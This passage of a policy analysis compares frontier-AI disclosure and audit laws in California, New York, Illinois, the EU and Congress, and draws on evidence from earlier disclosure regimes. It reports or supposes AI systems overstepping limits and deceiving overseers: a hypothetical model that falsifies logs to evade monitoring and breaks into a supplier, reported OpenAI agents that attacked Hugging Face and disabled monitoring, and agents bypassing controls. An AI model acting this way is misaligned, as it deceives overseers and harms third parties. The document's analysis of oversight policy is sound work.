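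A company that signs the Code must give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, its full framework within five business days of confirming it. By the day it puts a model on the market, it must also provide a Model Report that justifies its view that the risks are acceptable and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. It can redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it. The company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office consents and the company sends an interim version first.

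The Code also sets stricter requirements for the framework. The company must state and justify its criteria for accepting a risk, describe the safeguards it would need at each level of risk, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level reached so far. At least once a year, it must assess whether the framework is adequate and whether its staff have followed it. Unlike any Californian official, the AI Office therefore has a basis for challenging a weak framework.

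The public may see much less, because companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company could read that condition as permission to publish almost nothing, and it can remove sensitive commercial information from what it does publish.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A cyberattack by an AI agent is therefore reportable even if nobody is hurt and the agent deceived no one. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after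 that.

The Code is weaker on whistleblowers. Its seven examples of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against people who inform the authorities, so a company might argue that it satisfies the Code by following the other six. The EU's separate whistleblower directive applies regardless.

### What each audience gains and loses

People the drafter did not have in mind can use published information. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, expects consumers to cite companies' disclosures as evidence in suits over unfair or deceptive trade practices. Publication also makes it harder for a regulator to ignore a bad framework, because outsiders can read it and complain.

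Public disclosure limits how much detail a developer can safely give. Criminals and competitors can read the documents, so a developer cannot safely publish exactly how its safeguards work or which attack defeated them. The California Legislature gave this reason for keeping incident reports confidential, finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

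A regulator can receive those details, ask questions and compare companies. The EU Code of Practice's incident system sets deadlines of two to 15 days, so AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* overstates its speed in crediting it with giving regulators "real-time visibility" of the risks. The larger weakness is that outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator has understood a confidential report or acted on it. Confidential reports can also stay with one authority while another needs them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange them through an existing platform for financial regulators.

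A law can serve both audiences by requiring a developer to file the full framework with the regulator and publish a redacted copy. An official can then check whether each redaction was necessary. SB 53 instead gives the state the same redacted framework that the public gets.

### One developer's year

Suppose Meridian, the large company from the earlier example, operates in California and New York and has signed the European Code. It releases a model on 1 March 2027. On 7 June it makes a material change to its framework. On 9 August its engineers find that a copy of the model used inside the company has falsified its activity logs to hide from the monitoring team and has broken into a supplier's computers. Nobody is hurt or in imminent danger, and Meridian accepts that the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It resolves the incident on 30 September.

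The table assumes that Meridian always waits until the last permitted day and that it sends the states its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter.

| Date | Event or deadline | What the public sees | What the authorities see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Release of the model | Transparency report with risk summaries | AI Office: full Model Report |
| 7 June | Change to the framework | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
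| 14 June | EU deadline for the new framework | Nothing yet | AI Office: unredacted text and a log of changes |
| 30 June | Quarterly summary | Nothing | Both states: summary of internal-use risk |
| 7 July | State deadline for the new framework | New framework, possibly redacted, with a justification | Both states: the public version |
| 9 August | Discovery of the incident | Nothing | Nothing yet |
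| 12 August | New York's incident deadline | Nothing | New York: short report |
| 14 August | EU incident deadline | Nothing | AI Office: first report |
| 24 August | California's incident deadline | Nothing | California: short report |
| 29 November | EU deadline for the final report | Nothing | AI Office: root cause analysis |
| From 1 January 2028 | States' yearly reports | At most, anonymous totals | Governors and legislators: the same totals |

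New York learns of the incident 12 days before California, where Meridian may well have its headquarters. The public may never learn which company was involved unless Meridian, an employee or the supplier discloses it. If the break-in had put lives in imminent danger, Meridian would have had to alert an appropriate authority by 10 August.

Whether Meridian reports to the states also depends on its own judgment. If it decided that the deception did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk, it would report to neither state. It would still have to report to the AI Office, because a serious cybersecurity breach must be reported there whatever the company thinks it shows about catastrophic risk.

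### The choices that give the duty force

RAISE and SB 53 both require a company to follow the framework it publishes. Without that duty, a company could publish an impressive framework and ignore it, and the state would have to prove that a particular statement was false or misleading. But the duty also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose Meridian's framework says that two outside evaluators will test every model for help with biological weapons before release. An official can check whether they did. If Meridian changes this to "we consult outside evaluators where appropriate", the promise becomes almost impossible to break. A duty to comply therefore works best when the law also sets minimum content for the framework, such as a measurable threshold for each risk and the action the company will take when a model reaches it.

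Meridian could make that change at any time. RAISE copies SB 53's 30-day limit for publishing a material modification, and neither law specifies which version binds the company in the meantime. From 7 June to 7 July, Meridian might follow rules that only the company and the AI Office have seen. Lawmakers could fix this by making a new version take effect only when it is published, or some weeks later if the change weakens a safeguard. They could also require developers to mark the changes and keep old versions online.

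Vague terms shift further decisions to the company. SB 53 does not define a "substantially modified" model, and it leaves the developer to explain in its own framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to require a new report. Meridian could treat a year of large upgrades as a series of small ones. A drafter could instead require a new report after a stated amount of additional training, or whenever the model crosses one of the developer's own risk thresholds. For incidents, New York's "reasonable belief" is better than California's "discovering", because "discovering" leaves room to argue about when the deadline began.

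Redactions also need an outside check, because the developer alone decides what is necessary to remove and may describe specific details only vaguely. Filing the full text with a regulator would help, but the regulator would then need to protect a collection of security details worth stealing.

### The Stanford analysis and the law's defenders

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance. It rates the act "partial" on security, transparency and cooperation, "vague" on safety, accountability, governance, human-centered design and reliability, and "absent" on data stewardship and explainability. The analysis concludes that catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, while SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". It adds that SB 1047 would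 have scored higher on several principles.

Some of these ratings count against SB 53 for omitting things outside its purpose. Intellectual property rights in training data, for example, have little to do with the risk of a biological attack. The phrase "disclosure of intentions" is also too harsh, since large developers must publish the results of their risk assessments and follow their frameworks. The criticism about verification is much stronger, because the act requires no outside check of those results or of whether developers follow their frameworks.

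The law's supporters make a more modest claim for it. The California Legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It also acknowledged that safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. According to IAPP, Wiener presents the act as commonsense guardrails that leave room for innovation. The Chamber of Progress, a technology lobbying group, criticized even this version for imposing "sweeping restrictions".

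Anthropic, which supported SB 53, gives the best argument for it. Without a law, it says, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. SB 53 removes much of that pressure on disclosure, because no large developer can save money or protect its reputation by publishing nothing. It does much less to protect safety programs, because a developer that weakens one doesn't have to convince any official that its reasons are good.

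## Checking whether disclosure changes what companies do

Disclosure laws rest on the assumption that companies behave differently once they have to publish information about themselves. Governments have applied such laws to factories, water suppliers and restaurants, in some cases for almost 40 years, and economists have measured the effects. The evidence is mixed, and the best-known finding has not held up well.

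### Factories, water suppliers and restaurants

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Larger manufacturing plants must report every year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant. The inventory sets no limit on releases, but reported releases fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999, according to the EPA.

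Pressure from investors may explain part of the fall. James Hamilton's 1995 study *Pollution as News* found that the 436 listed companies in its sample lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in June 1989 when the EPA first released the data. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

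It is much harder to say how much of the 45% the inventory caused. The inventory covered the whole country from the start, and nobody had collected the same data before, so researchers have neither a comparison group nor a baseline. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which would have reduced some releases anyway.

The figures are also doubtful because plants estimate their own releases. In a 2006 study, *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with EPA air monitor readings and found that large reported drops did not always show up in the monitor readings. Lori Bennear's *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) describes another distortion in Massachusetts. A plant that uses 10,100 pounds of a chemical one year and 9,900 the next may fall below the reporting threshold, so its recorded releases drop to zero even though it has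 changed almost nothing. Bennear estimated that such thresholds could account for up to 40% of the state's reported decline.

Drinking water provides better evidence. Since the late 1990s, US water suppliers have had to send customers a yearly report on the contaminants they found and the health rules they broke. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people must mail it to each customer, while smaller ones can generally publish it in a newspaper. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead used this difference in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, also from 2008. They compared how violations changed at large and small suppliers, following 517 in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The policy reduced large suppliers' total violations by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

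This design has a baseline and a comparison group, which the pollution studies lacked. Its main weakness is that suppliers have some influence over their own test results. The same two economists and Katrina Jessoe later found in *Sampling Out* that some Massachusetts suppliers took more samples than the rules required, which made a bad result less likely to count as a violation of the bacteria standard. The earlier study also covers only one state, but it is still the strongest evidence here that publication can change conduct.

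The evidence from restaurant hygiene grades is weaker than its fame suggests. Los Angeles County introduced the grades in 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie's 2003 paper, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Inspection scores rose, restaurants with good grades earned more, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

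Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the last result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). When they added more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report, the 20% fall disappeared. Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness there was unusually high and would have fallen anyway. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. Restaurants may well have cleaned their kitchens, but there is now little evidence that fewer people fell ill as a result.

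### Whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

The water reports had several advantages that SB 53 mostly lacks.

| Drinking-water reports | Frontier AI under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| The government sets a limit for each contaminant | Each developer sets its own risk thresholds |
| Suppliers test for the same contaminants by set methods | Developers choose their own tests |
| Violations are common enough to count | Catastrophes are very rare, and few lesser incidents are reportable |
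| Large suppliers mail a report to every customer | Developers post long technical documents online |
| Suppliers usually know how to correct a violation | Developers have no agreed remedy for some risks, such as a model that deceives them |

The first difference is probably the most important. A customer who reads that her water broke the lead limit needs no expertise to know that something is wrong. But if a developer reports that a model has stayed below the company's own threshold for biological risk, the reader has to judge whether the threshold was sensible.

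The water study weakens the objection that disclosure won't work for frontier AI because the people at risk are often not customers who can switch to another company. Most households cannot change their water supplier either, yet large suppliers improved, perhaps because residents complained to local officials or because managers disliked mailing bad news to every home. People at risk from AI can also put pressure on politicians, as long as somebody explains the documents to them in plain language.

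Studies of disclosure cannot directly measure whether it reduces catastrophic risk. If a disclosure law cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of getting through ten years without one would rise from about 82% to 90%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the law had halved the risk. Researchers have instead studied what they can count, mainly what companies publish and whether they keep their promises.

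### How much companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives developers a score out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

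Some of this fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies, including Chinese ones for the first time. In 2024, every scored company wrote a report for the index, and each revealed new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators on average. In 2025, several companies, including Anthropic, did not submit a report, so the researchers searched for the information themselves. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

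Some companies, however, became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computation and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its models. This is a more serious gap for anyone judging safety claims, who cannot tell whether a model passed a test because the answers were in its training data.

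Wan and colleagues concluded that the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, rather than outside pressure on the industry. Their data come from before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so they can serve as a rough baseline for the law. But the index also covers subjects that SB 53 does not address, such as data, labor and energy, so a higher total score next year might have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

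The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) bears more directly on this question. The institute, an advocacy group focused on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and asked seven experts to grade them. The table shows the grades alongside the changes in the transparency index.

| Company | Transparency score, 2024 to 2025 | Safety grade, winter 2025 | Safety grade, summer 2026 |
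|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Down 5 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Down 14 | C+ | C |
| Google (DeepMind) | Down 6 | C | C |
| Meta | Down 29 | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D | D- |
| Alibaba | First scored in 2025 | D- | D- |
| xAI | First scored in 2025 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | First scored in 2025 | D | F |
| Mistral | Down 37 | Not graded | F |

Meta's safety grade rose after its transparency score fell by 29 points, partly because the two indexes measure different things. The safety index, from the Future of Life Institute, also grades information sharing separately from safety. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B-, their highest grades in any of the six categories. On existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very powerful AI, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D, so even the companies that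 explain themselves best did not persuade the reviewers that they have an adequate plan.

These grades are expert opinions rather than measurements. Each reviewer can weigh the evidence as they like, individual grades are confidential, and one of the seven reviewers leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. The index also includes one factual finding that favors disclosure laws. As legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) published or updated fuller safety frameworks. The timing suggests that the laws affected what companies wrote. But according to the Future of Life Institute, some of the new frameworks still lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release.

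### Whether companies keep their promises

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence from each of the 16 companies that eventually signed. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

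The study establishes that outsiders could not check many of the promises, but it does not prove that companies broke half of them. The researchers counted only what companies had themselves published by the end of 2024, so a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might guard its weights well and have good reasons not to explain how. Some of the 11 companies hardly develop models at all, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, since the White House created no way to monitor what companies did. They recommend precise commitments with a stated standard of evidence.

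SB 53 corrects part of that design because outsiders can compare a developer's conduct with its published framework, as they had a chance to do in the first year.

### The first year of SB 53

Little official evidence exists so far. The state's yearly incident reports do not start until January 2027, and Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the same deadline for the Attorney General to start publishing summaries of whistleblower reports.

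Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published their assessment for the Carnegie Endowment on 10 November 2026. They note that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented, such as models exploiting unknown software flaws and entering outside databases without permission. They want stronger outside evaluation. They also want California to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents and to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. They consider some basic questions unresolved, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

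They are meant to guide the officials who carry out the law, so they assess its design rather than measure its effects. The authors are well informed, but some are close to the subject. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

SB 53's reporting channel could not have informed the public about the year's most serious known incident, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the law keeps incident reports confidential. OpenAI announced the attack itself on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and later published technical and independent reports.

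Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, then subpoenaed OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November, alleging public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Both claims rest on laws much older than SB 53.

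The suit relies partly on OpenAI's own publications. Bonta cites the company's October report that agents working inside it could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive and that its lack of transparency hides the full extent of the problem. OpenAI replies that he has singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled yet, but the case already shows that disclosure can give a prosecutor material to use.

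A company that publishes frank reports about its failures supplies evidence against itself, so it has an incentive to investigate less and have less to report. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) makes a similar point about a different California law, which requires developers to describe their training data. If the penalty for silence is at most $2,500 per violation and an honest answer could invite a copyright suit, a developer may rationally choose to say nothing. SB 53's penalties are much larger, at up to $1 million per violation, but to work they must still exceed what a company expects to lose by being candid in each case.

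It will also be hard to tell whether SB 53 changed anything. Like the Toxics Release Inventory, it took effect for all the companies at once, and most of the information it collects did not exist in comparable form before. New York's law will not provide a comparison group because it covers largely the same developers. A legislature that wants to evaluate its law should require a first set of figures before the main duties begin, then ask every developer the same questions each year. One useful figure would be the number of times agents bypass a control per million hours of operation, including cases where nobody was hurt. Such events are common enough to count, and a fall in the rate would be informative if somebody outside the company checked that it was still looking for them.

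### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to classify dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required.

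OpenAI and The Midas Project disagree about when OpenAI's framework requires special protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the framework calls for these protections at the "high" cyber level. The Midas Project read this as applying to any model at that level. OpenAI replied that the protections are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and so had not needed the protections.

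OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the release. The group also doubted OpenAI's claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an older and weaker OpenAI model had already achieved the world's top scores on tests of independent work. OpenAI had based its conclusion on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, and it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

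OpenAI's interpretation is possible, but its timing is hard to defend. A company that interprets an unclear safety rule on the day it releases a model can choose the interpretation that permits the release. In contract disputes, courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. A disclosure statute could apply the same principle to safety frameworks, which would give companies a strong reason to write them clearly.

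The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding on the complaint appears to have become public since. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, and this complaint fit that prediction. Outsiders with no special access found the apparent contradiction within days, which was possible only because OpenAI had published its framework. But they could not establish whether the model had the disputed ability, and nobody knows whether the missing safeguards made the release more dangerous.

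By September 2026, the Midas Project had alleged at least three breaches that year. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian article based on reporting by Fortune, explains the newest ones. In May, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it committed to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign a level from one to three for each. The Midas Project found no such levels in the documents for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

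OpenAI denied any breach. It said that it had assessed these models under the older Preparedness Framework, and that the newer document explains how its practices match regulators' requirements. The Midas Project objects that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face attack had made urgent. OpenAI may have assigned the levels internally without publishing them, but outsiders cannot check this. Lawmakers could prevent much of this dispute by requiring each developer to name one document as its legal framework and, when releasing a model, to report the result for every risk category in that document.

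### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

The OpenAI dispute is about whether the company broke a rule it had published, whereas Anthropic openly removed one of its own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The policy was influential, and frameworks like it served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

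On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause training or delay new models, even when development outruns its safety measures. It cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation of the industry. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months.

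The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts more weight on disclosure and review. In effect, the company dropped a promise about its conduct and added promises to explain itself. The policy provides for a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules on publishing and redacting them and on choosing outside reviewers. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

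People disagreed about whether this broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post admitted that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding than it was. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some now consider such commitments worthless.

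The defense is a fair reading of the policy if the warnings were as clear as the post suggests. It is less helpful to a legislator, who needs to know whether a voluntary pledge will hold when it becomes expensive to keep. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Competition is a more convincing explanation for four companies retreating from similar pledges than the character of any one of them, and Anthropic's stated reasons support it. A legal minimum that applied to every company would at least remove the fear that a rival will gain by refusing to stop.

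A disclosure law would not have prevented the change. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary, but even if a developer put the same pledge in its framework under SB 53, it could remove the pledge by publishing the new text with a justification. Publication let everyone see what was removed and why, but people outside Anthropic cannot determine whether the danger increased, because they do not know whether the company would have paused under the old policy or whether it has since continued with a model that the old policy would have stopped.

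Anthropic also lists four further versions of the policy between 2 April and 8 July 2026. Anyone checking whether the company followed its own rules for a spring 2026 model must first work out which version applied when the model was released.

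## Writing an audit duty

Outsiders could not determine whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the ability that would have required extra safeguards, because OpenAI held the test records and controlled access to the model. An audit duty gives an independent party that access. Drafters have to decide what the auditor examines and when, whose standard applies, what access the auditor gets, and who reads the report.

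*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the only state that requires frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit. In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte and five colleagues from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Under the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), a "large" developer, which over three years has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, would need a yearly compliance audit. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also need continuing safety assessments by a licensed verification organization.

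| Text | What the auditor checks | When | Access | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Compliance with the bill | Yearly from 2026 | Unredacted materials | Public: redacted copy; Attorney General: full copy on request |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft (clause removed) | Compliance with the framework | Yearly from 2030 | All materials reasonably necessary | Attorney General: summary |
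| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Compliance with the act | Yearly from 2028 | All materials reasonably necessary | Public and two state offices: redacted copy |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (law) | Compliance with state law, or AI risks | No audit required | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | Compliance with the framework | Yearly | Records, staff and systems | Public: redacted copy; Commerce Department: full copy |
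| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | Adequacy of safety measures | Continuing, with reports at least every six months | Records, staff and systems | Public: redacted copy; Commerce Department: full copy |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Severe risks from the model | Before release, with exceptions | The model and relevant information | AI Office |

### Compliance or safety

How much a compliance audit reveals depends on what the law requires. SB 1047 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes. An auditor checking compliance would therefore have had to consider whether a model was safe enough. Illinois has no such ban, so its auditors do not have to consider this.

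The Illinois audit is still broader than a check of the framework. According to Levi and colleagues, it covers all of the developer's obligations under the act, including incident and transparency reports. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. This assessment could expose a weakness before it leads to a violation.

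The clause removed from SB 53 was narrower but had a useful feature. Besides checking whether a developer had substantially complied with its framework, the auditor would have listed every instance where the framework was too unclear to tell. That auditor might have found the ambiguity in OpenAI's rule on cybersecurity risk before the company had to interpret it during a release. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act requires auditors to report unclear promises, although the added burden would be small.

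New York removed its original audit requirement in 2026. A bill published by the New York State Senate would add "third party verifiers" to the state's law to check whether developers comply with their own frameworks.

A safety assessment requires much harder judgments, because the assessor needs some standard for deciding how much risk is too much.

### Whose standard the assessor applies

The FRONTIER Act supplies a standard, but a weak one. A developer's safety measures are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. A model with a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a $100 billion disaster has an expected loss of $1 billion, so it could pass if it brought its users $5 billion of benefits, even though a regulator would probably consider that chance intolerable. Strangers would also bear much of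 the risk, though users would receive most of the benefits. A drafter could avoid this by capping the probability of a catastrophe regardless of the benefits.

California considered having the state write the standards. A June 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a commission to set a "minimum compliance standard" and a more demanding "advanced safety standard", according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could have the expertise to write standards for fields as different as healthcare and cybersecurity. The signed law requires organizations seeking state designation to show expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so, according to Mondaq.

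The theory behind verification organizations comes from Gillian Hadfield, one of the outside experts consulted for California's November report, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their 2023 paper *Regulatory Markets* argues that governments lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI in detail, while self-regulation lacks democratic legitimacy. They propose that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw the license of any that failed.

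The FRONTIER Act follows this design closely. An organization applying for a license must submit a plan that sets out its tests and how it will keep them current. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security grants the license only if every part of the plan is adequate. The organization loses its license if models it verified fail to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. The threat of losing the license matters because the bill bars almost all lawsuits against licensed organizations over catastrophic harm.

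California's law does not require developers to buy oversight, so they have much less reason to use the organizations. SB 813 offers a modest incentive by making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a model. Mondaq suggests judges may treat the audit as a mitigating factor. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, says it developed and championed the verification model. It also supports the FRONTIER Act.

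A regulatory market works best when the government can measure outcomes. For example, the government could compare private regulators of self-driving cars by the number of crashes per million miles. Catastrophes from AI should be far too rare for that, so the government would have to judge verification organizations mainly by their methods, which requires much of the expertise it was trying to obtain from them. Drafters can reduce this problem by having two organizations occasionally assess the same model without seeing each other's results. The FRONTIER Act similarly lets the Under Secretary order a further assessment to reproduce earlier findings.

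### When the audit happens

Yearly audits are easy to plan, but they can come too late to inform the decisions that matter most. If Meridian, the large developer from the earlier examples, releases a model in March and its auditor reports in December, customers will have used the model for nine months before anyone outside the company learns that Meridian skipped a test. The auditor can still recommend changes for the next model.

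Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organization would keep reviewing a very large developer between regular reports. If new information invalidated an earlier finding that the safety measures were acceptable, the organization would have seven days to submit another report. The assessments would also cover models that a developer uses only internally, such as the unreleased one in the Hugging Face attack.

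The EU Code requires a company that signs it to have qualified independent evaluators test a new model for systemic risks before release, with two exceptions. The company can skip the outside tests if it shows that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the required assessment. It can also proceed without them if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when judging the risk.

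None of these texts lets an auditor hold up a release. SB 1047 prohibited unreasonably dangerous releases, but its auditor could only report on compliance. Companies that follow the EU Code must not release a model unless its risks are acceptable, but they judge that themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, an organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's release or use. The organization cannot do so itself. The bill's assessment provisions require a developer to respond to recommended corrections but do not directly require it to make them.

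Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further in a June 2026 essay quoted in the committee's analysis. He compared frontier models with airplanes and argued that authorities should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse.

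A legislature could require either a completed assessment or a passing result before release. Requiring only the assessment is easier because the law would not need an agreed pass mark, and officials would still receive the findings in time to act. Requiring a pass offers more protection, but the law would need a clear standard, a deadline for the assessor and a quick way to appeal. Without these, a cautious assessor could delay a harmless model indefinitely. A sensible first statute would require the completed assessment and leave any decision to block the release to a public official.

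Lawmakers also have to consider whether there will be enough qualified auditors when the duty begins. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection chose 2030 as the start date for SB 53's audit duty to give the market four years to develop. Industry groups opposing AB 1405 later described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent". But few firms will train auditors if no company has to hire them, so waiting for the market may prolong the shortage.

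Illinois starts the assessment duty on a fixed date, while the federal FRONTIER Act starts it one year after the government first licenses an organization with capacity to take on the work. The federal approach avoids forcing companies to hire unqualified assessors, but slow licensing could postpone the duty indefinitely. A drafter could add a final deadline, after which a government body would do the assessments until private organizations were ready.

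From January 2029, California will require anyone who audits compliance with its AI laws to be on the state's register. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Illinois's audit duty starts earlier, on 1 January 2028. The framework duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* starts the same day, so an audit early that year would have little conduct to examine.

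### Access and levels of assurance

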